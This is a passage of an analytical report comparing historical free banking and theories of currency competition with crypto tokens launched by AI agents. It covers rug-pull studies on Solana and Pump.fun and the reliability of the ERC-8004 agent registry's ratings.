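White now concedes that an earlier version of the chapter overstated how free the system was. In 1765 Parliament banned notes for less than £1 and notes that let the bank delay payment. White still doubts that compulsory unlimited liability held back competition, because the banks kept it for 20 years after an 1862 act allowed them to limit their liability. Carr and colleagues point out that the act didn't apply to banknotes. An 1879 act made limited liability much more useful to note-issuing banks, and all seven that still lacked it adopted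 it in 1882. White also mentions the collapse of the City of Glasgow Bank in 1878, which reminded shareholders how much they could lose. But Carr and colleagues' argument is stronger, because the banks had no real chance to turn down limited liability before 1879.

That rule did much to protect noteholders. After the Fife Bank failed in 1829, the owner of each £50 share had to pay £5,500, and the bank's creditors recovered everything. Scottish law, unlike English law, let creditors take a debtor's land, and anyone could check public records to see how much land a bank's partners owned. Kroszner (1995), in *Free Banking*, suggests that Scotland's lightly regulated system could suit emerging economies, provided they can enforce high limits on owners' liability.

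### The Suffolk system

New England's clearing system depended on one bank, the Suffolk Bank of Boston. According to Financial History (2019), the Suffolk led a group of Massachusetts banks that set up the system in 1825 to clear the large numbers of notes coming into Boston from country banks, as banks outside the city were known.

To join the Suffolk system, a country bank agreed to redeem its notes at par and kept a balance at the Suffolk Bank that earned no interest. When the country bank's notes turned up in Boston, the Suffolk could redeem them from this balance, so nobody had to carry them back to the bank that issued them. A bank that issued too many notes would run down its balance.

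A country bank could refuse to join the Suffolk's system, but it still owed coin to anyone who presented its notes. The Suffolk could collect those notes and demand payment at the bank's own counter without notice, much as the Royal Bank had done in Edinburgh a century earlier. A bank that expected this had to keep extra coin in its vault, where it earned nothing, so staying out was expensive too.

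Banks in the Suffolk system bought and sold each other's notes at par. *The Efficiency of Self-Regulated Payments Systems* finds that this allowed New England to avoid the discounts that people elsewhere applied to banknotes in trade. Through those discounts, noteholders elsewhere paid the cost of redemption, whereas under the Suffolk system the issuing bank paid it by giving up interest on the money it kept at the Suffolk Bank. If a bank kept $5,000 there that could have earned 6 percent, and $100,000 of its notes passed through Boston each year, it would lose $300 a year in interest, or three-tenths of a cent per dollar of those notes.

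The way the Suffolk divided these costs helped bring the system down. *Making the Little Guy Pay* (Bodenhorn 2002) found that large Boston banks had pressed the Suffolk to shift the costs onto small country banks. Many members resented this and quickly joined a rival clearing network when one appeared.

Historians disagree about whether the Suffolk system was a form of private regulation or a way for Boston banks to exploit other banks, and there is good evidence for both. The system's rules discouraged banks from taking excessive risks while benefiting from public trust in New England notes generally. But the Suffolk Bank also stifled competitors and could punish banks that refused its terms.

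When members left the Suffolk, they moved to another clearing network, which suggests that they valued clearing but thought the Suffolk charged too much for it. Their decision to join is weaker evidence that they valued clearing, because some may have joined only to avoid surprise demands for coin. A rival network might have forced the Suffolk to offer better terms decades earlier. No bank had this much power in Scotland's exchange, because each member kept its own reserves and settled through an agent in Edinburgh.

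### Sweden's record

Private banks in Sweden issued notes from 1831 to 1902 in competition with the Riksbank, the bank owned by parliament. According to Lars Jonung's chapter in Dowd's collection, none of them failed to redeem its notes, and the notes stayed at par with the Riksbank's throughout. The banks gradually agreed to redeem one another's notes at par. They also paid tax collectors to exchange private notes for Riksbank notes, which people needed to pay taxes.

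Even these careful banks tried to slow the return of their notes. One bank in central Sweden opened a small office near the Norwegian border, hoping its notes would circulate in Norway. Others hired agents to spread notes in places from which the notes would be slow to come back.

Jonung attributes the banks' safety mostly to their owners' unlimited liability. Newspapers printed the shareholders' names, and a shareholder could sell only with the approval of the others, who didn't want to share liability for the bank's debts with somebody poorer. The owners watched lending closely. From 1846 to 1855, the eight private banks together lost only about 14,000 kronor, while the law required each to have subscribed capital of at least a million.

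Sweden is weaker evidence that competition protects noteholders. The government decided who could open a bank and turned down eight applications in 1858 alone. As a result, many banks had little local competition from other private issuers. The government also helped one bank during the crisis of 1857 and another in 1878, although the banks' charters said it never would. Without that help, one or two banks might have failed. But noteholders lost little in either Scotland or Sweden, even though the two countries had very different rules on who could open a bank. This suggests that the owners' liability protected noteholders more than free entry did.

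### Which tokens could clear?

Clearing requires an issuer that must pay on demand, rivals with a reason to return its notes regularly, and known members that would suffer if excluded. Stablecoins come closest to meeting these conditions. *Free Banking Stablecoins* (2025) uses the Scottish and American experience to argue that banks and other companies should be free to issue competing stablecoins, and stresses the need for reserves and coordination. Such issuers could accept each other's coins at par and settle the difference in dollars every day. They would have the same motive as the Scottish banks to return a rival's coins, because an issuer can earn interest on the reserves behind its own coins.

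For stablecoins, daily clearing would test whether the issuer's reserves existed and whether the issuer could turn them into cash quickly. It wouldn't need to curb over-issue like Bank A's, because an issuer that obeys the GENIUS Act's reserve rules can't lend out new coins the way Bank A lent out new notes. A dishonest issuer could still pass the test by borrowing to make its payments, as the Ayr Bank did for more than two years.

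AI companies couldn't clear Venice's DIEM token on its present terms because it provides computing credit but no right of redemption. Another company that accepted DIEM couldn't present it to Venice for payment. If several AI companies issued credits that any holder could redeem, they could accept each other's credits and settle only the difference between what they owed each other. ClawCoin, the proposed currency for agents, is meant to be redeemable, but its issuer would need other issuers to clear with.

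A standard agent-launched token meets none of the conditions. Shutting its creator out of an exchange would achieve little, because the creator could launch another token. More importantly, the creator owes nothing that another issuer could collect, so redemption cannot restrain the creator. If a merchant accepts $5,000 worth of a token launched through Bankr and sells it into the trading pool, the token's creator earns $57 in fees, whereas bank A lost $5,000 in coin when $5,000 of its notes came back.

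## Can competition restrain an issuer that promises no redemption?

Competition probably can't reliably restrain an issuer that never has to redeem its currency. Such an issuer can lose only its reputation, and flooding the market may earn it more than that reputation is worth. Code that caps the supply stops the issuer from creating more units, but the issuer can still sell the units it holds or launch another token.

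### Hayek's proposal

In 1976, with inflation above 10 percent across much of the industrialized world, the economist Friedrich Hayek proposed letting people use any currency they liked. In *The Denationalisation of Money* he went further and proposed that private banks issue their own currencies. Each would have its own name and unit, and its price in other currencies would float. None would be a claim to gold or dollars.

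If one bank issues crowns, another issues florins, and the first prints too many crowns, each crown buys less every month and people switch to florins. The risk of losing customers gives the first bank a reason to limit the supply. Hayek expected dishonesty by any issuer to lead to "rapid displacement of the offending currency by others", and he doubted that government currencies would survive the competition.

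Hayek's private money is quite different from free banking, in which rival banks issued claims to the same dollar or pound. Hayek opposed free banking and dismissed it as a hobby horse of cranks, as George Selgin points out in *Forward to the Past?*, a 2023 ECAEF conference essay. A standard Clanker token has its own unit and a floating price, so it is more like Hayek's private money than a banknote.

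### Why the brand matters

Milton Friedman argued in 1960 that private unbacked money would become nearly worthless. As long as a note is worth more than its paper, somebody can profit by printing another, so notes will multiply until they are worth no more than the paper.

Klein (1974), in *The Competitive Supply of Money*, argued that competition leads issuers to print too much only if people can't tell one issuer's money from another's. A firm that copies an established currency keeps all the proceeds of its new notes, while everyone who holds that currency shares the loss in value. If each currency has its own name and a floating price, a firm that prints too much mostly damages its own brand.

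There is good historical evidence that issuers who share a brand issue too much. In the first half of the eighteenth century, four New England colonies accepted one another's paper money at par. Each colony could spend whatever it printed, while the loss of value fell on all four, and their money depreciated much more than the middle colonies' money. The Second Bank of the United States had similar trouble after 1816, when it required each branch to redeem the other branches' notes at par. Its western and southern branches issued too many notes, and the bank dropped the rule in 1818. But these cases don't show that issuers with separate brands will restrain themselves.

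Tokens only partly meet Klein's condition. A blockchain makes it very hard to forge a unit of an existing token, but it doesn't protect the token's name. Anyone can launch another token called FROG, just as a stranger launched CLAWD under the name of someone else's agent.

### What is honesty worth to the issuer?

Klein calls the value of an issuer's reputation its "brand-name capital" and compares it to collateral, which the issuer loses if it cheats. The lost value disappears instead of going to the customers, as ordinary collateral would.

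An issuer that cares only about money will stay honest if:

*E* ÷ *r* ≥ *G*

*E* is the yearly profit from running the currency honestly, *r* is the rate at which the issuer discounts future income, and *G* is the one-time gain from flooding the market.

Suppose a currency is worth $100 million and earns its issuer $4 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, running the currency honestly is worth $4 million ÷ 0.10, or $40 million. If the issuer could capture the whole $100 million by dumping new units on the market, it would make $60 million more than by staying honest.

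The issuer doesn't need to capture all of it. If it doubles the number of units and people still value the whole supply at $100 million, the new half is worth $50 million, more than the $40 million the honest business is worth. Growth makes honesty more attractive, but perhaps not by enough. If profit grew by 4 percent a year forever, the honest business would be worth about $67 million.

The issuer's incentive to stay honest therefore depends on how quickly holders react. If they notice the new units and the total value drops to $30 million before the issuer has sold any, the issuer can make at most $30 million by cheating and does better to stay honest. Klein's main argument assumes that an issuer's reputation suffers as soon as it issues too much. He concedes in a footnote that, with a delay, only the cost of putting more money into circulation would stop the issuer from taking all its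 customers' wealth. Before the Civil War, the law required a bank's head cashier to sign every note, which limited how fast the bank could issue them. Software can create billions of tokens in one transaction.

Klein thinks users can protect themselves by choosing issuers with more to lose. In the example, an honest business would be worth $100 million only if it earned $10 million a year. That money has to come from users, who in Klein's model pay for confidence by accepting less interest than they could earn elsewhere. Ten percent a year is a lot to pay for a currency from an honest issuer when dollars are available.

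Klein concludes that competition can restrain an issuer if users estimate the gain from cheating as accurately as the issuer does. This is hard, because they would need to know the issuer's income, how much it cares about the future, and how quickly other users would leave.

### A promise that nobody should believe

Later economists strengthened the objection. In *What do we know about Currency Competition?* (1985), Hellwig distinguishes inside money, which gives its holder a legal claim on the issuer, from outside money, which doesn't. Banknotes and most stablecoins are inside money. Outside money is worth only what the next person will pay for it.

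Suppose an issuer of outside money promises never to create more than the first batch. If people believe the promise, they will pay a good price for that batch. But once the issuer has been paid, it can earn more only by breaking the promise. Buyers who foresee this won't pay for the first batch. Hellwig shows that if the issuer can't bind itself in advance and buyers anticipate what it will do, the only possible value for the currency is zero. Economists call this time inconsistency.

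Hellwig also doubts that users would necessarily abandon the currency whose issuer printed the most. Between 1970 and 1981 the number of German 100-mark notes grew by 128 percent and the number of 50-mark notes by 38 percent, yet one 100-mark note still bought two 50s. Hellwig thinks the rate held mainly because people expected it to. Two private currencies could trade at a fixed rate for the same reason. Printing more of one would then lower the value of both, and each issuer would have a reason to print faster than the other, as the New England colonies did. The comparison with German notes is rather strained, because a single central bank issued both notes and stood ready to exchange them. The prices of agent-launched tokens float, so this race to print is unlikely to be their main problem.

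Taken literally, Hellwig's main result implies that a token with no promise behind it and no binding limit on its supply should be worthless. Many people have paid for unbacked tokens, and MOLT's market value briefly reached $93 million. But a positive price is weak evidence that the issuer will avoid issuing too much, because buyers may trust the code that limits the supply or hope to sell before everyone else does.

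No historical case directly tests Hayek's proposal. Klein reports that Americans in the free banking era generally refused irredeemable notes, whatever the discount, with minor exceptions in Kentucky and Tennessee. Several currencies have sometimes circulated in one country at floating rates, as gold and paper "greenbacks" did during the Civil War, but most of these episodes were brief. This evidence suggests that people preferred redeemable money when they could get it, but it doesn't show how Hayek's banks would have behaved.

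Hellwig suggested that firms bid for an exclusive franchise to issue money rather than compete within the market. Each bid would include a schedule for the money supply. A public commission would choose the winner, so the scheme depends on an authority that can hold the winner to its schedule.

### A model of competing currencies

Fernández-Villaverde and Sanches (2017), in *Can Currency Competition Work?*, built a mathematical model with cryptocurrencies in mind. In the model, buyers and sellers are strangers who can't trade on credit, so they need money. At first, the only money is a fixed number of private currencies that nobody promises to redeem.

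Each currency has many small issuers, much like Bitcoin's miners, who earn new coins by running computers. No single issuer can affect the currency's value, so this model leaves out the sudden betrayal in the $100 million example. It deals with slow overproduction instead. An issuer's profit in each period is:

*profit* = *v* × *n* − *c*(*n*)

Here *v* is the value of one unit, *n* is the number of new units the issuer makes, and *c*(*n*) is the cost of making them. The issuer keeps making units until the next one would cost as much to make as it is worth.

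If the first few units in each period cost almost nothing to make and later ones cost more, issuers will add some units every period as long as the currency has any value. The supply then grows without limit while demand for money is limited, so the currency's value can't stay stable.

Suppose every unit costs the same to make, say a dollar's worth of computing. When a unit is worth one dollar, issuers gain nothing by making another, so the supply and the value can both hold steady. Fernández-Villaverde and Sanches call this a partial vindication of Hayek. But the cost of production restrains issuers here, as it does with gold, and issuers of a token that costs nothing to create have no such restraint.

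Even in this favorable case, the currency's value can also fall to zero without anyone issuing more of it. If people expect a currency to lose value, they hold less of it, which makes it lose value. One of the model's simplified versions shows how this could happen. With a fixed supply and no government money, its equation reduces to:

*g* next period = (*g* this period)²

Here *g* is the currency's value divided by its value one period earlier. If *g* is 1, the value never changes. If *g* starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19, so a currency that began at $1 is worth 90 cents after one period, then 73, 48, 21 and 4 cents. The model has infinitely many such paths, and Fernández-Villaverde and Sanches say they have no basis for predicting whether stability or collapse is more likely.

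They also consider currencies issued by automata, programs that follow a fixed rule instead of seeking profit. A cap on the supply makes a stable value possible even where profit-seeking issuers would keep adding units. A cap doesn't guarantee stability, since the collapse in the example happened with a fixed supply. A government could also drive such currencies out of use by keeping the total value of its own money high enough, with taxes paying for the policy.

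The result changes when the automata own assets that produce income. Suppose a program collects rent from a building and uses some of it to buy back its own currency. In the version of the model that Fernández-Villaverde and Sanches solve, this income rules out the paths on which the currency's value falls to zero, and the only remaining outcome is that the currency steadily gains value.

Agent-launched tokens generate income from trading fees, but it usually goes to their creators instead of supporting the tokens' value.

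### Does a cap in the code solve the problem?

A supply cap addresses the promise in Hellwig's argument. In his ECAEF essay, Selgin says Bitcoin solves the time inconsistency problem because its software fixes the supply's growth rate, up to 21 million coins, and no one can alter it. Fernández-Villaverde and Sanches call such rules only a "quasi-commitment", since a network's users can change the code if enough of them agree. Selgin is probably closer to right about Bitcoin in practice, because holders would have to agree to dilute their own coins. But if one person can rewrite a token's contract, its cap is only as reliable as that person's promise to keep it.

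Clanker strictly caps the number of units, but creators can hold a large share of them, and selling those units affects the price in much the same way as issuing new ones.

Suppose the creator of a Clanker token locks 30 billion tokens in a vault and puts the other 70 billion into the pool, at the same starting price as before. The pool formula becomes *T* × (*W* + 7) = 490. Leaving aside fees, buyers who pay in 7 WETH receive 35 billion tokens. When the vault opens, the creator sells all 30 billion tokens for about 6.5 WETH. The buyers still have their 35 billion tokens, but only about half a WETH is left in the pool to pay for them.

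A cap on each token also doesn't limit the number of tokens. A creator who has ruined one token's reputation can launch another within minutes under a new name. Fernández-Villaverde and Sanches assume a fixed number of currencies and leave the entry of new issuers to future research, so their results on caps don't cover this case. Most creators would lose little by starting again, since even during the Moltbook boom the average Clawnch token had earned its agent only about $150 in fees.

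A fixed supply makes a currency scarce but not necessarily stable, because if demand halves, the price halves. Selgin argues that a stable currency would need a program that adjusts the supply to unpredictable changes in demand, and as of 2023 he knew of no free-floating cryptocurrency that did this successfully. Many "algorithmic" stablecoins, which rely on code rather than redeemable reserves to hold their value, had failed by then.

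Selgin also questions Hayek's assumption that users want a currency with a steady value. People may prefer one that they expect to rise in value, and he attributes most of Bitcoin's popularity to this hope. If so, competition encourages issuers to offer the prospect of a gain rather than stability, which is consistent with the Moltbook boom.

### Would an AI agent be a more credible issuer?

An AI agent has some apparent advantages over a human issuer. Its operator can publish its instructions, and the agent could in principle run for decades. It might also be more patient. If it discounted the future at only 2 percent a year, the honest business in the earlier example would be worth $200 million to it, twice the most it could gain by dumping.

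That calculation assumes the agent will stay in charge. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that its operator shuts it down or replaces it, the agent should discount its future income by roughly 22 percent a year, and the honest business is worth only about $18 million. If the operator holds the keys to the agent's wallet, the calculation should use the operator's discount rate, which may be much higher than the agent's.

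Publishing an agent's instructions doesn't bind its operator, who can change them or switch to a different AI model. Holders may not find out until after the tokens have been sold. The agent's reputation is also weaker collateral because agents can be copied. An operator can run the same agent under a new name after a scandal, and strangers can imitate a trusted agent and sell tokens to its followers. An operator can also stop paying for the agent's computing, leaving a token that still trades but nobody manages.

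This is reasoning rather than evidence. Klein and Hellwig wrote decades before such agents existed, and the automata in Fernández-Villaverde and Sanches's model are fixed programs that make no decisions, so they resemble Clanker's contracts more than an AI agent.

A supply limit in a contract that nobody can change is equally credible whether a person or an AI agent launched the token. An agent could add something by using its judgment, for example by creating tokens when demand rises and buying them back when it falls. But it would then need the power to create tokens, and whoever controls the agent would have that power too.

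## How do tokens launched by AI agents fail, and can buyers tell in advance?

Most new tokens fail within a day, typically because insiders sell their holdings to later buyers. Buyers can check for some kinds of fraud before they pay, but the most common kind shows few signs until the selling starts. The large studies of token failures cover tokens launched by both humans and machines, so they don't give a separate failure rate for agents' tokens. They are still useful because agents' tokens trade in much the same kinds of pools as other tokens.

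### How a rug pull works

A rug pull is a scheme in which insiders drain a token's market or sell all their holdings, leaving other holders with a nearly worthless token. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to Collapse*, studied rug pulls on Solana, where anyone can create a token for less than $20. They began with 68 fraud reports they could verify, covering 117 tokens, and found that insiders had taken buyers' money in one of three ways.

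The rarest failure, with two cases, was a freeze. The creator of a Solana token can keep freeze authority, the power to lock other people's accounts. Buyers whose accounts are locked can't sell or move the token, while insiders can still sell at the price those buyers pushed up. Legitimate teams typically give up this power when they create the token, and anyone can check on the blockchain whether they did.

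In another 26 cases the insiders emptied the pool. A creator who puts tokens and money into a trading pool gets receipts that any holder can exchange for a share of the pool's contents. Promotion then brings in buyers, who put money into the pool and take tokens out. The creator hands in the receipts and takes the money, leaving the buyers with tokens that the pool has almost no money to buy back.

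The other 89 cases were pump-and-dumps, which insiders can carry out without any special power over the token or the pool. They hold a large share of the tokens, sometimes spread over many wallets to make ownership look dispersed. They attract buyers with paid endorsements and fake social media accounts, or by trading with themselves to make the token look popular. Once the price is high enough, they sell everything at about the same time.

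Some launchpads, including Clanker and Pump.fun on Solana, keep creators from withdrawing the pool's money. Someone buying a token that an agent launched through one of them should therefore worry mostly about a pump-and-dump.

### How common are rug pulls?

Chen and colleagues turned the three patterns into rules that software could apply to blockchain records. They ran the rules on 100,063 tokens that appeared in the first half of 2025 on Orca, Raydium and Meteora, three exchanges that handle more than 80 percent of Solana's trading. The rules flagged 76,469, or 76 percent, as likely rug pulls: 60,402 pump-and-dumps, 15,606 emptied pools and 461 freezes.

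The median time from a token's creation to the insiders' first profitable transaction was about 35 minutes. Freezes took longer, with a median of nearly 12 hours. Chen and colleagues traced at least $151 million to the insiders, or about $2,000 per token. Many schemes caught very few people, though, and the median token among the 117 verified cases had nine holders.

Chen and colleagues excluded tokens that never got beyond Pump.fun's own launch system, because nearly all of them become worthless soon after launch and would have dominated the sample. The 76 percent figure therefore covers only tokens that reached an ordinary trading pool.

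The pump-and-dump label is probably a better measure of collapse than of fraud. To get the label, a token had to fall below five transactions an hour and lose more than 73 percent of its holders in a steady decline. An honest token that people bought and then lost interest in might also meet those rules. Three researchers checked 382 of the tokens and found only one mistake, but they mainly checked whether each token's history fit the rules. Their check is therefore good evidence that the software applied the rules correctly, but much weaker evidence that the rules identify fraud.

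The rules also missed some rug pulls. In a random sample of 100 unflagged tokens, nine were rug pulls that took three to seven days, longer than the 24 hours the software mainly covered. Of the other 91, about 15 percent, or 14 tokens, were still trading normally six months later. If the sample is representative of all unflagged tokens, about 3 percent of the original 100,063 lasted that long, though this estimate is rough because it rests on so few surviving tokens.

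Other estimates vary widely. Chen and colleagues cite a study that found rug pulls in about 55 percent of Solana's new tokens or pools, and a report by the firm Solidus Labs, which suspected rug pulls in 93 percent of 388,000 pools on Raydium. The estimates probably differ in large part because the studies defined rug pulls differently.

### Which launches reach the wider market?

Every Pump.fun token starts with the same pricing formula. The launchpad sets the first price as if the pool already held 30 SOL, Solana's currency, and buyers then add real SOL. When they have added 85 SOL, worth about $17,000 in September 2025, the token "graduates" to an ordinary pool. Graduation shows only that buyers added that much money, and the price may collapse soon afterward.

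*Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) followed all 655,770 tokens that people and programs created on Pump.fun in one month. Of these, 4,338 graduated, or about 0.66 percent (the paper gives 0.63). The median successful token took 4.4 minutes to graduate.

The best early sign that a token would graduate was reaching a given amount of SOL in few trades. Tokens that got there in a few large purchases were much more likely to graduate than those that needed hundreds of small ones, even excluding tokens that graduated in fewer than ten trades. Tokens also did better if more of their trades came through Pump.fun's website, where people usually trade, and fewer from programs that call the contract directly.

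Marino and colleagues then asked whether such signs were good enough to make money. On Pump.fun, a token's price rises with the square of the SOL in the pool. Let *v* be that amount, including the imaginary 30 SOL. Graduation comes at 115 SOL, so someone who buys at *v* and sells at graduation receives (115 ÷ *v*)² dollars for each dollar spent. If the buyer loses everything when a token doesn't graduate, buying breaks even when:

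*chance of graduating* = (*v* ÷ 115)²

At 80 SOL, the chance would need to be 48 percent for a buyer to break even. It was about 35 percent, so a buyer could expect to get back 73 cents on each dollar (0.354 × (115 ÷ 80)² = 0.73). The table gives the same calculation for buyers who knew more about the token.

| What the buyer knows when the pool reaches 80 SOL | Chance of graduating | Average return on $1 |
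|---|---:|---:|
| Only the amount in the pool | 35.4% | 73¢ |
| At least 30% of trades came through the website | 43.6% | 90¢ |
| One of the 100 most successful recent traders has traded it | 42.7% | 88¢ |
| One of the 100 most successful recent creators launched it | 40.9% | 85¢ |

Each sign in the table raises the chance of success, but not above break-even. The last row is also based on only 93 tokens. The chance did rise above break-even late in launches by the ten most successful creators, but that result is based on even fewer tokens.

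The test is crude. A real buyer could improve the result by selling a failing token before it became worthless, but would also pay a 1.25 percent fee on each trade. The test still suggests that a buyer can know a fair amount about a token's chances and lose money on average, because the price has already gone up.

### Sellers who come back

A buyer who sees only one token can't tell whether its creator has done the same thing before. Gafarov (2026), in *Serial Rug-Pull-Like Exits on Pump.fun*, looked for repeat sellers among 424,216 launches in nine periods of one to three days each between April 2024 and December 2025. Gafarov chose these periods because they looked interesting, so they are not a random sample.

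The study searched for tokens whose price at least doubled and then fell by at least 80 percent within ten minutes, while the SOL in the token's pool fell by at least half. The creator, or a group of wallets linked to the creator, also had to have bought in the first minute and made at least half of the sales around the collapse.

Gafarov found 679 such episodes, or about 1.6 per 1,000 launches. This is far below 76 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Gafarov's rate is based on all Pump.fun launches, about two-thirds of which never took in the 5 SOL needed to count as an episode. Gafarov also required concentrated selling by insiders, which Chen and colleagues did not require when they identified pump-and-dumps.

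In 64 percent of the episodes, nearly all of the insiders' selling came from the creator's wallet. The median time from peak to collapse in those cases was 26 seconds, so a buyer watching the price would have had almost no time to sell.

In one of the clearest cases, in May 2025, 65 outside wallets spent 40 SOL on a token over about four minutes, and its price nearly quadrupled. Twelve linked wallets then sold 24 SOL worth of tokens within seconds, and the price fell 87 percent in 11 seconds. The linked wallets made about 9 SOL on the token, and everyone else together lost about the same amount.

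To find repeat sellers, Gafarov linked creators if one had sent SOL to another or if the same wallet had first funded both. Sixty-two groups had at least three episodes each within a single period, and together accounted for 307 of the 679 episodes. February 2025 had 32 such groups, whereas randomly reassigning the episodes among that period's launches typically produced seven. This much repetition is unlikely to be chance, though a shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls the wallets.

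Whether the groups made money is less clear. In six of the nine periods, they received more SOL from selling their own tokens than they had spent buying them, and in the other three they received less. Trading costs of about 2 percent each way would turn some of the small gains into losses. The figures also leave out unsold tokens and any income from elsewhere. Outside buyers can lose money even when the people who launched the token don't profit much.

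### What happened to tokens tied to AI agents?

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* provides the best evidence on tokens tied to AI agents, whoever launched them. The researchers, some of whom work for the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital, chose 11 Solana projects with public treasuries, meaning wallets whose trades anyone can follow. They estimated the gains and losses of all 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens.

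The tokens fell by an average of 93 percent from their peaks, while SOL fell 54 percent from peak to trough that year. Both figures measure losses from the peak price, so they don't show what a typical holder lost.

Estimates for individual wallets give a rough measure of how holders fared. By the end of February 2026, the median holder had lost money in nine of the eleven projects and broken even in the other two. The losses were usually small, and the largest median loss was $29.69. About 62 percent of wallets had lost money and 28 percent had gained, and holders as a group were down $191.7 million. The top 1 percent of the winning wallets, 2,590 in all, took 81 percent of the gains.

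These numbers are approximate because the method counts any tokens that arrive in a wallet as bought at that day's price. Somebody who received free tokens that later fell in price would appear to have lost money. The sample also covers fairly prominent projects, so we can probably infer little from it about the thousands of tokens that people and agents created during the Moltbook boom.

A market value far above the assets in a project's treasury was one warning sign buyers could have seen in advance. The largest project, ai16z (later renamed ElizaOS), reached a market value of $2.7 billion, while its treasury assets peaked at $23 million, less than 1 percent of that. Axelrod, an agent project on another blockchain, had a peak market value about 10,000 times the most its treasury ever held. But this sign would not have helped buyers choose among the 11 Solana tokens, because all of them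 fell by at least 88 percent.

It was also unclear whether agents or people had decided the treasuries' trades. The ElizaOS team told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. Even good trading might not have helped token holders much, because the study found no reliable link between a treasury's performance and its holders' returns. The treasuries were still up $34.3 million when the holders were down $191.7 million.

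### What has replaced the note reporter?

Token buyers can use software to check a token's contract, look up the history of the wallets behind it, or consult a public register of AI agents, but they have no single equivalent of the note reporter.

Contract checks are fast and work well for what they cover. On Ethereum, creators often write their own token contracts and can hide a rule in the code that stops buyers from selling. Researchers have built tools that scan for these traps. All standard Solana tokens run on one shared program, so there is no custom code to scan. Buyers can instead check whether the creator has kept freeze authority and who holds the receipts for the pool.

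Even a perfect check for freezes and emptied pools would miss the pump-and-dumps, which made up 79 percent of the rug pulls Chen and colleagues studied. Contract checks are therefore more like a note reporter's descriptions of counterfeits than its price list. They can reveal a trap in the contract, but they can't show whether the people holding most of the tokens are about to sell.

A token's name and website don't help buyers much either. "AI" and "agent" were among the most common words in the names of suspected rug pulls, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare them with other tokens' names, so the words may simply have been popular that year. More than 1,000 of the names, such as "USDTea" (after the stablecoin USDT), imitated a known token or brand. Only 14 percent of the suspected rug pulls listed a website, and fewer than a third of those links led to a real, working project site.

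A blockchain records every trade, so wallet histories are in some ways better than anything a note broker had. But one wallet may show only part of an operation. The most profitable wallet in Marino and colleagues' data made 1,793 sales and no purchases, presumably because other wallets had bought the tokens and passed them on. In Gafarov's data for June 2025, the creators' own wallets appeared to make money on their tokens, but the wallets linked to them had lost more than the creators' wallets gained.

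### The agent registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain. Each agent gets a public entry that can describe its services, and anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate the agent. The system opened on January 29, 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13.

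Only 0.9 percent of the registrations counted as genuine. To qualify, an entry had to be more complete than most, and its owner had to have done something with it after setting it up. About half were more or less empty, and another 47 percent were filled-in templates that nobody had touched since setup. This is a harsh test, because an agent could work well even if its owner never updated the entry.

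Xiong and colleagues' main measure is looser, requiring only a valid registration file that lists at least one service. Roughly 7 percent of registrations qualified overall, with 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base. Some of those services may not work, but 7 percent is probably closer than 0.9 percent to the share of real agents.

The ratings were in worse shape. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100, and some entered an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's own summary simply averages the numbers, and it allows enormous positive or negative values. One reviewer can therefore move an average to any target by entering:

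*rating* = (*n* + 1) × *target* − *n* × *current average*

Here *n* is the number of ratings the agent already has. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this but wouldn't stop inflated averages, because the median agent would still need only one more top rating to reach an average of 90.

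Submitting a rating costs about a quarter of a cent on Base and five and a half cents on Ethereum. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7 percent of the ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

Xiong and colleagues also traced who first put money into each reviewer's wallet. They flagged reviewers who shared a funder with other reviewers, which came to 74 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 91 percent on Base. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 87 percent of the rated agents on Base would have no rating. The test might also flag strangers who funded their wallets from the same exchange, unless the researchers screened exchanges out. But some cases are hard to explain innocently, such as one operator on Base who funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100. After that, 79 of the wallets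 did nothing more.

Even accurate ratings would be a poor guide for token buyers, because the registry rates agents rather than their tokens. An agent might do excellent research for its customers and still sell all of its tokens.

Note brokers were better placed to judge issuers because they risked their own money. A broker who misjudged a bank was left holding its notes. A reviewer who gives a bad agent a top score typically loses only the cost of submitting the score, a few cents at most.

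### Why cheap identities weaken reputation

A reputation deters an issuer from cheating only if losing it would cost the issuer more than it could gain by cheating. If a new name costs $20 and buyers treat it just like an old one, an issuer that ruins its old name loses only $20, however many people it cheated.

Buyers can solve part of this problem by paying less for tokens from new issuers. Note brokers similarly discounted new banks' notes more heavily until the banks had a record of redeeming them.

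The creator of a token that promises nothing can build a record only by not selling, and a creator who doesn't sell this week may just be waiting for a higher price. Buyers could insist on a long record anyway, but this would shut out honest newcomers along with dishonest ones.

Starting another free bank would have cost far more than launching another token. In Dwyer's example, even a founder who borrowed most of the money put in $5,000. Chen and colleagues found 78 large groups behind suspected rug pulls. The median group was involved in about 48 tokens and made about $5,000, which suggests a profit of very roughly $100 per token. With so little profit per token, the business works only if launching another one is cheap.

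Cheap identities also make good reputations easier to fake, as the 80 wallets on Base show. An agent's entry in the registry is a transferable token, so someone could buy an established agent and take over its ratings. Nineteenth-century swindlers could also buy a respectable bank, but that cost much more.

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes, including requiring reviewers to prove that they paid the agent and limiting the total influence of wallets with the same funder. Both would probably help, but proof of payment is weaker because an operator could pay its own agent from another wallet it controls and lose only the fees. Xiong and colleagues also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed their rating. This would make false ratings expensive, but somebody would have to decide the disputes.

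### How do tokens compare with free banks?

| | Free banks | New tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share failing | Almost 30% between 1837 and 1862 | 76% of the Solana tokens that reached three major exchanges; more than 99% of Pump.fun launches never graduated |
| Lifetime | Average of 2 years in Indiana and 7.9 in New York | Median of 35 minutes until insiders in suspected rug pulls first took a profit |
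| Loss | About 22¢ per dollar of failed banks' notes in four states; 33¢ in Illinois from 1861 | No comparable figure; 11 agent tokens fell an average of 93% from their peaks |
| Warning | Discounts could widen up to two years before a failure | Some of the creator's powers are visible at launch, but the selling may take seconds |

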